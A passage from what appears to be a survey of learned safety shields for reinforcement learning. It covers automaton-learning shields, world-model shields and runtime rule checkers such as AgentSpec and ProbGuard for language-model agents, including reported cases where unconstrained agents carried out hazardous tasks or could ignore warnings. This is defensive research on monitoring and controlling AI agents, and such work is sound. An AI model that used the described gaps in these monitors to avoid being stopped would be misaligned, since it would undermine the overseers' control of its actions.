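### If the probabilities change

Counting every past observation equally works only if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose an action has caused 500 accidents in 10,000 tries, and a change in the weather then raises its risk from 5% to 20%. On average, the overall accident rate passes a 10% limit only after another 5,000 tries, which include 1,000 accidents.

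*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, a forerunner of Brorholt and colleagues' method, gives old observations less weight. The computer keeps a number αⱼ for each possible outcome j of an action. After every try, it multiplies all the numbers by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the number for the outcome that occurred. The estimated probability of outcome j is αⱼ divided by the sum of all the numbers. With λ = 0.99, the last hundred or so tries dominate the estimate. In the weather example, the estimate would pass 10% after about 40 tries and eight accidents.

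The method was designed for traffic lights. A shield at a junction observes how many cars are waiting on each road and can overrule the controller that sets the lights. As in the later work, the structure of the model is known. If each of four queues can shrink by one car, stay the same or grow by one, and the controller has two possible commands, every action has 3⁴ · 2 = 162 possible outcomes.

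In one simulation, the controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green. After 500 seconds, one road's share of arriving cars rose to 65%. Waiting times grew sharply without a shield, but updating the shield every 500 seconds reduced them by orders of magnitude. The first model counted at most three waiting cars per road, so it treated longer queues as queues of three. The computer raised this limit whenever it observed a longer queue, up to 14 cars on the busiest road.

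These shields minimise a weighted sum of two penalties, one for unequal queues and one for overruling the controller. They set no limit on the probability of an accident, and the controllers tested did not learn. A wrong estimate only made drivers wait longer, so the researchers did not face the conflict between gathering data and avoiding harm.

The experiments mostly used λ = 0.3, which gives the latest observation 70% of the total weight. Other values made little difference to waiting times, but weighting recent observations this heavily would be unsuitable for rare dangers. After an accident followed by five uneventful tries, the accident would contribute only 0.2 percentage points to the estimated risk.

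Suilen and colleagues adapt linearly updated intervals to changing systems with a small modification. PAC intervals can't be modified in the same way because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey of such models, describes linearly updated intervals as effective in experiments and quick to adapt, but not formally guaranteed to be correct.

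## Learning the whole system as an automaton while the agent trains

Brorholt and colleagues' method still requires a designer who can list every possible outcome of every action. Waga and colleagues drop that requirement, so their algorithm must infer even the number of states in the system.

The paper says the method requires no prior system knowledge, which is true of the system's dynamics, but the designer still supplies the safety rule and decides what the shield observes. In a car-racing test, for example, the shield's inputs were whether the car was on the road, on the grass or outside the arena, and whether the road ahead curved left, curved right or ran straight. The software worked these out from the colours of certain pixels. A designer who chooses these inputs already has some idea of what matters for safety.

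### From a list of histories to a shield

The model is a Mealy machine, an automaton that produces an output every time it changes state. Its input at each step is a pair (a, e), where a is the agent's action and e is the environment's move. Its output is the label that the shield observes next. In the water tank, a opens or closes the valve, e gives the amounts that flow in and out, and the output includes whether the level is low, safe or high.

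The method repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The computer records each episode as a sequence of inputs and outputs.
2. It arranges the records in a prefix tree, which has one node for each history. Histories that begin in the same way share a branch until they diverge.
3. It merges nodes that behave alike, using a variant of an algorithm called RPNI ("regular positive and negative inference").
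4. It combines the resulting machine with the safety rule to form a safety game, solves the game as for a known model, and blocks every losing action.
5. The agent trains with the new shield and produces more histories.

Without merging, a shield could block an action only if the agent exactly repeated a history that had already ended in a safety violation. Such repetitions are rare. The water tank has six possible inputs per step, four with the valve open and two with it closed, so there are about 60 million possible ten-step histories.

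RPNI works through the tree from the shortest histories to the longest, comparing each node with the states it has already kept. Two nodes are compatible if merging them would not force the machine to give two different outputs for the same sequence of inputs. If RPNI finds a compatible state, it merges the node and its subtree into that state. Otherwise, it keeps the node as a new state.

### How one accident can block many actions

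Consider a goods lift with two buttons. M moves the lift, and D opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open. Moving the lift with the door open causes an accident. Every episode starts with the door closed, but the shield has no door sensor and observes only "fine" or "accident". Suppose the agent has completed four episodes:

| Buttons pressed | Outputs |
|---|---|
| M, M | fine, fine |
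| D, M | fine, accident |
| D, D, M, M | fine, fine, fine, fine |
| D, D, D, D | fine, fine, fine, fine |

RPNI begins with the empty history and compares the others with it:

- After D, pressing M causes an accident, but at the start it is fine. The algorithm keeps D as a separate state.
- After M, nothing in the records contradicts the starting state, so the algorithm merges the two.
- After D, D, the sequences M, M and D, D give the same outputs as at the start. The algorithm merges these two as well.

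The last merge made D, D the same state as the start, so D, D, D must be the same state as D. The machine now has two states, which correspond to a closed door and an open one, although the computer was given no description of a door.

The accident happened when the agent pressed M in the second state, so the shield blocks M there. The agent has never pressed M after three presses of D, but the shield blocks M there too. It also blocks M after five presses of D and after M followed by D, although neither history appears in the records.

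### Why states need shared evidence before they merge

Standard RPNI merges nodes unless the records contradict the merge, so it can merge nodes wrongly when there are few records. Suppose the agent's first episode is D, M and ends in an accident. The agent has not yet tried M with the door closed, so no record distinguishes the start from the state after D. The algorithm merges them into one state in which M causes an accident, and the shield then blocks M everywhere. The agent can never move the lift, so it can never collect the record that would correct the error.

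Waga and colleagues therefore allow two nodes to merge only if the records show the same continuation of inputs and outputs from both, and it is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. After the episode D, M, the two nodes share no continuation, so they stay separate and the agent may still press M at the start.

Apart from rounding, the threshold is

MinDepth = min((longest allowed episode − average episode) / average episode, 5).

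If episodes can last up to 100 steps, an average length of 25 gives a threshold of 3, and an average of 50 gives a threshold of 1. Early in training, episodes are often short because they end in failure, so the threshold starts high and falls as the agent improves, which makes the algorithm merge more readily. The paper leaves a closer study of this threshold to future work.

A high threshold can block merges that would prevent accidents. In the four-episode example, the longest continuation that the start and D, D have in common is two steps, so with a threshold of 2 the algorithm would not merge them. The agent could then have a second accident by pressing M after D, D, D.

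The threshold also makes a lockout less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that after the accident in the first episode, the agent presses D seven times in the second. The start and the state after D now share a continuation of six presses, which is enough to merge them even at the maximum threshold. The shield then blocks M permanently. An agent that explores at random would probably try M at the start before this happened, but a large system offers many more opportunities for such errors. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by letting random actions bypass the shield, but Waga and colleagues make no such exemption.

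### Why the shield blocks nothing at the start

Waga and colleagues also change the safety game. In the usual construction, an action with no recorded outcome has no transition that keeps the game in a safe state, so the shield would block it. Early in training this would apply to almost every action. Waga and colleagues add an extra state s⊥, in which everything is safe, and set

E(s, (a, e)) = s⊥ whenever the model has no transition for (a, e) in state s.

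They justify this by minimal interference, since the records contain no evidence against the action.

Before the first episode, the tree has a single node and no transitions. Every action leads to s⊥, and the shield blocks nothing. It cannot prevent the first accident, consistent with the argument about learners without prior knowledge.

The same rule delays the discovery of traps, as in the earlier example of a corridor that leads to a fatal room. Merging can shorten the delay, because the records of one state also count for any state merged with it.

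The rule also applies to environment moves that have not yet occurred. Suppose the agent shares a grid with another robot and has entered a certain cell ten times, and the other robot has moved away each time. The shield keeps allowing the move because it has no record of the other robot staying, but it blocks the move after a single collision.

Finally, the game never leaves s⊥, so once the agent takes a step that the model does not cover, the shield can no longer track the system's state and allows every action for the rest of the episode. The classic shield does the same after its abstraction fails, but that failure indicates an error in the model, whereas uncovered steps are normal early in training.

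### What the safety theorem requires

Let M be the real system and M̂ the learned machine, with output functions Λ and Λ̂. The learned machine abstracts the real system if, for every sequence of inputs w that is possible in M,

w is also possible in M̂, and Λ̂(w) = Λ(w).

If M̂ abstracts M, then every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the safety rule, whatever the environment does. The proof of this theorem is the same as when a designer supplies the model.

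The condition fails if the machine does not cover even one possible history, and the records alone cannot show that it covers them all. The theorem therefore gives no protection early in training, and nobody can tell from the data when the protection begins.

RPNI recovers the correct machine once the data contain a characteristic set, a collection of histories rich enough to identify the system's states and transitions. The shield may prevent the agent from ever collecting this set by blocking some of the necessary actions. Waga and colleagues argue that a smaller set is enough, one that is characteristic for the part of the system the agent can still reach. The data will eventually include this smaller set if the agent eventually explores every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. A shield built from these data blocks every unsafe action.

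This guarantees safety only in the limit. Unlike a PAC guarantee, it does not bound the number of episodes or accidents before that point. It also covers only safety, so the lift agent that can never press M satisfies it.

The argument also requires the system to be deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's move are fixed. The environment may choose its moves at random, as long as the shield can observe them. Suppose a drone takes the same actions on two flights, but on one of them a gust of wind pushes it off course and it crashes. If a sensor records the gust, the two flights have different inputs, and a Mealy machine can reproduce both. Without the sensor, the flights could have the same inputs but different outcomes, and no Mealy machine can reproduce both records.

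### Results in seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks and modified most of them to fit these assumptions. They removed randomness that the shield could not observe, and they used a single track for the car race. In a task where a taxi may break down after hitting a barrier, they treated the breakdown as a move by the environment. For each task, they trained 30 controllers with no shield, 30 with the dynamic shield, and 30 with an older method called safe padding.

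In all seven tasks, the dynamic shield had the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour, but the size of the reduction varied. In the car race, where the undesired behaviour was leaving the road and spinning indefinitely, the number fell by about 77%, from 180 to roughly 40. In a 5-by-5 grid with a second robot that moves at random, the number fell by only 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

Each run had a fixed number of training steps, so these figures also give the average number of steps between failures. In the grid, this rose from 14 to 18, which is still far from safe. In the car race, it rose from about 1,100 to almost 5,000. The random robot probably explains much of the difference between the two environments, because each of its moves creates a new branch in the tree.

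The table reports the results of the best controller from each run, averaged over the 30 runs, and the total time for training and testing. The best controller is the one with the highest average reward, and the researchers estimated its safety from 30 episodes.

| Task | Reward without a shield | Reward with the dynamic shield | Safe episodes without a shield | Safe episodes with the dynamic shield | Minutes without a shield | Minutes with the dynamic shield |
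|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 918.89 | 921.81 | 100% | 100% | 31 | 101 |
| Grid with a second robot | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% | 3 | 76 |
| Walk beside a cliff | −69.13 | −65.93 | 100% | 100% | 6 | 14 |
| Taxi | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% | 6 | 10 |
| Car driving around a block | 28.83 | 29.81 | 100% | 100% | 14 | 168 |
| Robot on a pavement | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% | 13 | 107 |
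| Car race | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% | 128 | 209 |

The dynamic shield produced the controllers with the highest reward in five tasks, but those with the lowest in the grid and pavement tasks. Waga and colleagues suggest that merging is responsible for the low rewards, because a shield that generalises from past failures may also block harmless actions that the agent needs to try. The lift agent that cannot press M is an extreme example.

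The extra computing time reached 154 minutes for the car driving around a block. Most of this time is spent choosing which states to merge. Waga and colleagues consider it acceptable for training that can run overnight. The relative slowdown is smallest for tasks that are already slow to simulate. The car race took about 64% longer with the shield, while the small grid took around 25 times as long.

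### Safe padding learns without merging

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) introduced safe padding, which limits the agent to a set of actions considered safe and expands the set as the agent learns.

The agent starts with a belief about its own movements, which may be inaccurate, and it can see which states within a certain distance are unsafe. The computer estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from counts, then looks H steps ahead:

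u_H(x) = 1 if x is a visible safe state, and 0 otherwise

u_k(x) = minₐ Σ P̂(x, a, x′) · u_{k+1}(x′)

risk(s, a) = 1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · u₀(s′).

The shield blocks an action if its risk reaches a critical level. In a state the agent has rarely visited, the shield checks as far ahead as the agent can observe and allows only the safest action. As the agent visits the state more often, the shield allows more actions and checks fewer steps ahead, eventually only one.

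The minimum in the second line makes the method very cautious, because risk is calculated as if the agent chose the worst action at every later step. Suppose one of the four moves from a cell is certain to end in a pit. The worst-case chance of staying safe from that cell is zero, so a move that certainly leads into the cell has a calculated risk of 100%, even though the other three moves from there may be harmless.

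Hasanbeig and colleagues tested safe padding on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. A move had an 85% chance of going as intended and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it where it was. The agent started with a model in which every move succeeded. Over 500 training episodes, 36.48% ended in an unsafe state without safe padding and none did with it. Safe padding also reduced the time to convergence from 500 episodes to 170. In a game of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, it reduced the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.69% to 10.77%.

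Both results call for some caution. The researchers set the critical level to 82% because it was close to the true reliability of the moves, and they chose the viewing distance to suit the bridge. They write that both settings should be conservative in an unknown environment. For Pacman, the paper reports a 47.31% success rate over 20,000 episodes without safe padding, but also states that the agent needed 80,000 episodes for its first win, so the two figures cannot describe the same experiment.

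Safe padding keeps separate counts for every state, so an accident in one state provides no information about similar ones. Waga and colleagues give this as one reason it did worse than their method. They add that it is often so pessimistic that it classifies no action as safe, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield. In the grid with a second robot, safe padding had 7,322 undesired episodes, more than the 6,996 without any shield, but in the car race it reduced them by roughly a quarter.

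The comparison tested how safe padding performs without prior knowledge of the system's dynamics, a setting it was not designed for. Because safe padding estimates probabilities, it can also handle unobserved randomness, which dynamic shielding excludes, but these tests could not show that advantage.

### Learning an automaton with probabilities

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses IoAlergia, an algorithm that both merges states and estimates probabilities. It also starts from a prefix tree, but records how often the agent has followed each branch. It merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what has followed them, and produces an MDP.

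Suppose that moving right has led to a fall in 30 of 100 tries after one history and in 3 of 12 after another. The rates, 30% and 25%, are too close to distinguish with so few tries. If nothing else separates the two nodes, the algorithm merges them and estimates the risk at 33/112, or about 29%. The estimate for the less familiar history then also uses the data from the familiar one. The algorithm shares RPNI's weakness, because a test with little data rarely detects a difference even where one exists.

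From the learned MDP, the computer calculates the safety probabilities Pₕ(s, a) as for a known model, and blocks action a if

Pₕ(s, a) < λ · maxₐ′ Pₕ(s, a′).

In the experiments, λ was 0.95 and the horizon was only two steps. If the safest action has a 90% chance of staying safe, the shield allows any action with at least an 85.5% chance.

An untried action counts as one that leaves the state unchanged. It uses up a step without adding any risk, so

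Pₕ(s, untried) = Pₕ₋₁(s) ≥ Pₕ(s),

and the shield never blocks it. Training therefore begins with a shield that allows everything, as in Waga and colleagues' method. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues propose the opposite rule, under which an untried action counts as a violation. Exploration is over by then, so blocking unfamiliar actions no longer keeps the agent from learning.

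The tests used 24 slippery grids with pits, in three families with eight sizes each. Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, with a new shield after every 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times.

- In the zigzag grids, where the direct route runs past pits, the shield made almost no difference at the three smallest sizes. From the fourth size, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as unshielded agents needed. At the two largest sizes, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.
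- In the grids with slippery shortcuts, the shield made hardly any difference at any size.
- In the grids with walls, it helped from the fourth size upwards. On the largest, every shielded agent had learned to reach the goal by about episode 18,000, while unshielded agents did not reliably do so by the end.

In the grids with walls, the shield helped when the learned MDP had fewer states than the grid had cells. On the smallest grids, the MDP had more states than cells, because the algorithm adds states to distinguish cells that have the same label but can behave differently.

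The labels may account for part of the shield's benefit. They gave the terrain of the agent's cell and the directions of any neighbouring pits, while the learning agent received only its coordinates. The shield's model could learn that moving right is fatal when a pit is on the right, and apply this elsewhere. An unshielded agent had to learn about each pit separately. A fairer test would have given the same labels to both agents.

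Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot enforce absolute safety. Shielded agents generally had fewer violations where they learned faster, but in the largest zigzag grid the number of violations still varied widely between runs at the end of training.

### Remembering each catastrophe

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give up on models altogether. The computer keeps a table C of every combination of state and action that has turned out to be catastrophic, and the shield allows

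∇(s) = { a : (s, a) ∉ C }.

If the table rules out every action in a state, a default policy takes over. The shield is meant to stop the agent from making the same mistake twice, and its design guarantees this if the table is correct. The table also blocks only actions with a recorded catastrophe, so the lockout in the lift example cannot happen.

However, the table does not generalise. In the lift example, it would not block M after D, D, D until the agent had caused an accident there, unless the recorded state already included the door's position.

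The method rests on three assumptions, which Shperberg and colleagues call strong. The environment must be discrete, because in a continuous one the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. There must be few enough catastrophic combinations to store. Most importantly, something must tell the agent which action was the mistake, even if it came long before the failure. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator could trace a failure back to its cause, or that experts could do so, as they do after aviation accidents. The method of Waga and colleagues does not need this help, because it finds the losing action by solving the safety game, but only after the records cover every apparent way to avoid the failure.

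The test environment was a grid in which some cells could contain invisible lava, and the arrangement could change from one episode to the next. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were around 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, most of them extremely rare. The agent received 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The researchers added the table to PPO (proximal policy optimization) and compared the combination with ordinary PPO and several other safe-learning methods, with five runs of each.

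The agent with the table was the only one that quickly converged to the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. All the other methods repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO usually learned to stand still, probably because repeated losses of 1,000 points outweighed any reward from moving. One risk-averse method made mistakes at a lower rate than the agent with the table, but only because it hardly moved.

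Agents can easily share a table. When ten agents did, they converged about ten times faster than agents with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. Shperberg and colleagues have in mind fleets of self-driving cars, where all the other cars could learn from one car's accident how to avoid another. The table also remained valid when the goal changed. In a version of the task with three possible goals, only the agent with the table learned to reach them, after 30,000 steps on average, while the others learned not to move.

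These results depend on the environment, which the researchers designed so that no mistake resembled any other, so generalising from one mistake to another could not help. In a system with many similar hazards, an agent using a table would need a separate accident to learn to avoid each one. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining a table, which prevents exact repetitions, with a learned classifier that recognises similar mistakes.

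### Shields without an automaton

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) also start without knowledge of the environment, but they replace the automaton with a contrastive autoencoder. This neural network compresses its inputs into short lists of numbers and learns to place examples of the same kind close together and examples of different kinds far apart. Their method, ADVICE, is a post-shield for continuous environments, where a prefix tree is of little use unless a designer first assigns each observation one of a small number of labels.

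## Shields for images, continuous control and software agents

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so camera images, like continuous states, almost never repeat exactly. A single image can also omit important information, such as the direction a car is moving.

The autoencoder of Bethell and colleagues needs some examples of danger before it can recognise it. Another approach is to train a neural network to predict what happens next, and to judge an action by using the network to simulate its consequences. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes an early shield of this kind, called latent shielding.

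### Simulating the future with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend latent shielding to look further ahead. The designer supplies no transition graph and no safe action, but does have to supply labels that state after each step which facts are true, and a rule such as

¬collision ∧ (red light → stop),

which means that the car must not collide and must stop at a red light.

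The method builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network, called a world model, to predict how the environment will develop. The network compresses each image, together with a memory of what came before, into a short list of numbers called a latent state. It learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. Goodall and Belardinelli add an output that predicts a cost, which is C if a state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise.

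Training repeats these steps:

1. The computer trains the world model on recorded experience.
2. It trains a task policy in simulated runs to collect as much reward as possible.
3. It trains a backup policy in the same way to keep the cost as low as possible, ignoring reward.
4. In the real environment, the task policy proposes an action. The shield simulates m runs that start with this action and continue with the task policy.
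5. If the share of runs without a violation is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses one.
6. The computer adds the outcome to the recorded experience.

Here Δ is the permitted risk and ε allows for errors in the estimate. In the experiments m was 512, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09, so the shield allowed an action only if at least 99% of the runs were safe. At most five of the 512 runs could contain a violation.

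The shield is dynamic, and it cannot reliably block unsafe actions until the network has learned from labelled violations. Training starts with random episodes, and if none contains a violation, the network learns to predict a cost of zero everywhere. The backup policy also starts untrained, so the shield may at first replace one dangerous action with another. A designer who already has a backup policy, such as braking in a car, can use that instead of training one.

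### Looking beyond the end of a simulation

The simulated runs last only 15 steps because prediction errors accumulate. To judge the next 30 steps, the computer trains two more networks, called safety critics, to estimate the discounted cost that follows the end of a run. The lower of the two estimates is added to the cost of the run itself. A run counts as safe if

total cost < γ^(T−1) · C,

where T is 30 and γ is a discount factor. A violation at step t costs γ^(t−1) · C, so any violation in the first 30 steps reaches the limit. If γ were 0.99 and C were 1, the limit would be 0.75. A violation at step 10 would cost 0.91 and one at step 40 would cost 0.68.

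However, a critic estimates an average, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose every simulated run ends in a state with a 50% chance of a crash on the next step and no danger after that. An accurate critic adds at most 0.5 to the cost, which is below the limit. The shield then counts all 512 runs as safe, although about half would crash on the next step.

### What the sampling bound covers

If the shield could sample runs from the real system, its estimate would be within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, after

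m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.09 and 512 runs, δ is only about 0.0005. But the shield samples from the world model, and more samples from a wrong model only give a more precise wrong answer. If the model has never experienced a submarine running out of oxygen, it may predict that this never happens. Five million simulated runs would then look as safe as 512.

A second theorem therefore adds a condition on the model. In every state, the predicted probability of any set of next states may differ from the true one by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps. For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, this is 0.003. The proof assigns half of ε to the model's error and half to sampling, so the number of runs becomes

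m ≥ 2 · ln(2/δ) / ε².

With 512 runs, the confidence falls from more than 99.9% to about 75%. A confidence of 95% would require 911 runs.

The condition on the model is also too weak for the proof. Suppose the real system has a 0.3% chance of a violation at every step and the model predicts none. This satisfies the condition, but over 30 steps the model underestimates the risk by

1 − 0.997³⁰ ≈ 0.086,

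almost twice the 0.045 that the proof assigns to it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, measure the model's error differently. Their new condition limits the difference to ε/(2n), which closes the gap.

Both conditions are hard to check. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate how many samples would be enough for a system small enough to count transitions. With four actions, four possible next states, a permitted error of 0.003 and 95% confidence, the agent would have to try each action about 11 million times in a given state. For images, DreamerV3's training reduces an upper limit on the model's error, but the designer can't tell from this how much error is left. The researchers acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn every component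 from scratch.

### Results in Atari games

The 2023 experiments compared the shielded agent with ordinary DreamerV3 and with a version that penalises violations and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. Each agent trained once on each game, for 10 million steps.

| Game | Safety rule | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty only | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
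|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Don't get hit or overheat | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | Don't go out of bounds or shoot before clearing the ball | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | Don't crash the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | Don't lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
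| Seaquest | Don't get hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung Fu Master. In Enduro, two older algorithms without a world model or a shield had even fewer violations, at 108,000 and 129,012. The shielded agent scored much higher in Assault and Seaquest, probably because avoiding violations also helps a player score. With only one run per game, though, luck could account for much of the best score.

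Even with the shield, the agent broke the rule in Seaquest about once every 250 steps. Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest shield had no violations, but it enforced a narrower rule and read its inputs from the simulator's internal state.

### Results in continuous control

The 2024 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without entering hazards. The robot receives images as input. Its actions are continuous forces, so the shield cannot list them all.

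Applied unchanged, the method produced erratic rewards. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy, which learned only from reward, kept proposing the direct route through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task policy's return:

return − α · (predicted cost),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. They also tested two refinements. One of them shrinks the influence of the rewards from any simulated run that contains a violation, so that the policy learns little from profitable but unsafe behaviour.

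The table compares the shield and simple penalty with an agent that had an automatically adjusted penalty and no shield. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Violations, shield and penalty | Violations, penalty only | Return, shield and penalty | Return, penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier course | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.32 | 19.15 |
| Point robot, harder course | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.64 | 15.78 |
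| Car | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.87 | 11.23 |

The shield cut violations by between 43% and 63% but lowered the return in every task. Training lasted a million frames, or 1.5 million on the harder course, and the robots still broke the rule at least once every hundred frames or so on average. When the researchers extended training on the easier course to 10 million frames, the agent with the simple penalty became unstable and finished with a return of 16.60. The agents with the two refinements stayed stable and reached 19.45 and 18.66, close to the 19.74 of the agent without a shield.

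### A learned model that chooses among safe actions

Errors in a learned model matter less if the shield does not rely on that model for safety. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes that the designer supplies every possible outcome of each action, the safe states at each time step and a fallback controller. The shield can therefore block unsafe actions from the first step, without any data. The learned model only helps the agent choose a good action among the safe ones.

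A shield that always substitutes the same action can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a new obstacle blocks the route the agent has learned, and the shield's substitute action is to stop. The agent then proposes the same move at every step, and the shield stops it every time.

Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that records the outcomes of past actions and replays them for extra practice. The predictive shield uses the same records during operation:

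1. It checks whether the agent's policy will stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the agent follows it.
2. If not, the computer copies the agent's estimates of future reward for nearby states. It updates the copy in simulated steps, replacing every unsafe action with the fallback.
3. The agent usually picks the action that the copy rates best, and the shield checks it once more. Now and then the agent picks at random, which helps it escape from loops.

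The computer makes a new copy whenever it needs one and leaves the original estimates unchanged, so the agent can immediately return to its old route if the obstacle disappears.

Jin and colleagues tested the predictive shield on grids of up to 49 cells. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. An agent with an ordinary shield got stuck in front of them, and one with the predictive shield and N = 0 went in a loop. With N = 1, the agent reached the goal, taking on average 6% more steps than the shortest route. In the second test, a gate stayed closed until the third step. An agent that had retrained with the gate initially closed took 13 steps, while the agent with N = 1 took 9. The agent with the ordinary shield did well by waiting at the gate, but it would have waited forever if the gate had stayed closed.

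Planning took about 1.2 seconds per step in the first test with N = 1, and 1.8 seconds with N = 2. Moving obstacles would be harder to handle. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the largest grid. If the shield had to keep the agent out of all those cells, the agent would have little room to move.

### Fixed rules for language-model agents

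In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions, such as running code or controlling a household robot, and other software carries them out. Nobody can list everything such an agent might read or write, but a shield can check its actions as they pass through that software.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has three main parts:

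- **Trigger:** the agent is about to transfer money.
- **Check:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** ask the user for permission.

A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider. The shield needs no data and can intervene from the agent's first action, but it protects only against dangers someone has described.

In one test, an agent received 25 kinds of risky programming instruction, with 30 examples of each. It ran code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which fits these counts if one excludes the 58 programs in two categories that turned out not to contain the requested bug. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged a different 58 to be harmless.

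In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios designed to lead to violations, the car followed the rules in every run.

The researchers wrote the programming rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result does not show how many dangers a designer would anticipate. Rules written by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, were less complete. They caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

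### Predicting violations from logged behaviour

Some dangers build up through steps that are harmless on their own. For example, suppose a household robot is allowed to leave the kitchen while the stove is on, but for no more than ten minutes. A rule that is triggered only when the time is up responds too late to prevent the violation. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to predict such violations from records of the agent's earlier behaviour.

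The designer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Three facts give at most eight states. The computer then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state, and builds a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. The agent's usual choices are already part of the probabilities:

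P̂(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k),

where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of moves from s, and k is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. If the log contains 30 moves from a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred still gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%. The shield can therefore respond to a danger that is missing from the log, provided that the designer has listed it as possible.

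While the agent runs, a model checker calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the software either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's instructions. Only stopping the agent is shielding in the strict sense, because the language model can ignore a warning.

The researchers tested both responses on household tasks, with a chain built from 30 recorded runs of each task.

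| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe runs, but also prevented more than four-fifths of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent at the same threshold led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5.

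The researchers also used the method to predict traffic violations by a simulated self-driving car, which was not controlled by a language model. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest average warning, 38.7 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100%. A threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, but average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds and were under a second in three of the seven scenarios. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate the risk, so the shortest warning would arrive too late.

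Thirty runs are too few for a PAC guarantee. The researchers calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, it would take 185 to 1,016 runs, but only with a simpler estimate that treats every transition missing from the log as impossible.

The chain stays fixed during operation, and the researchers leave updates to future work. Because the probabilities also reflect the agent's behavior, they can become outdated even if nothing in the kitchen changes. An engineer who replaces the language model or rewrites its instructions would have to record new runs and build a new chain.
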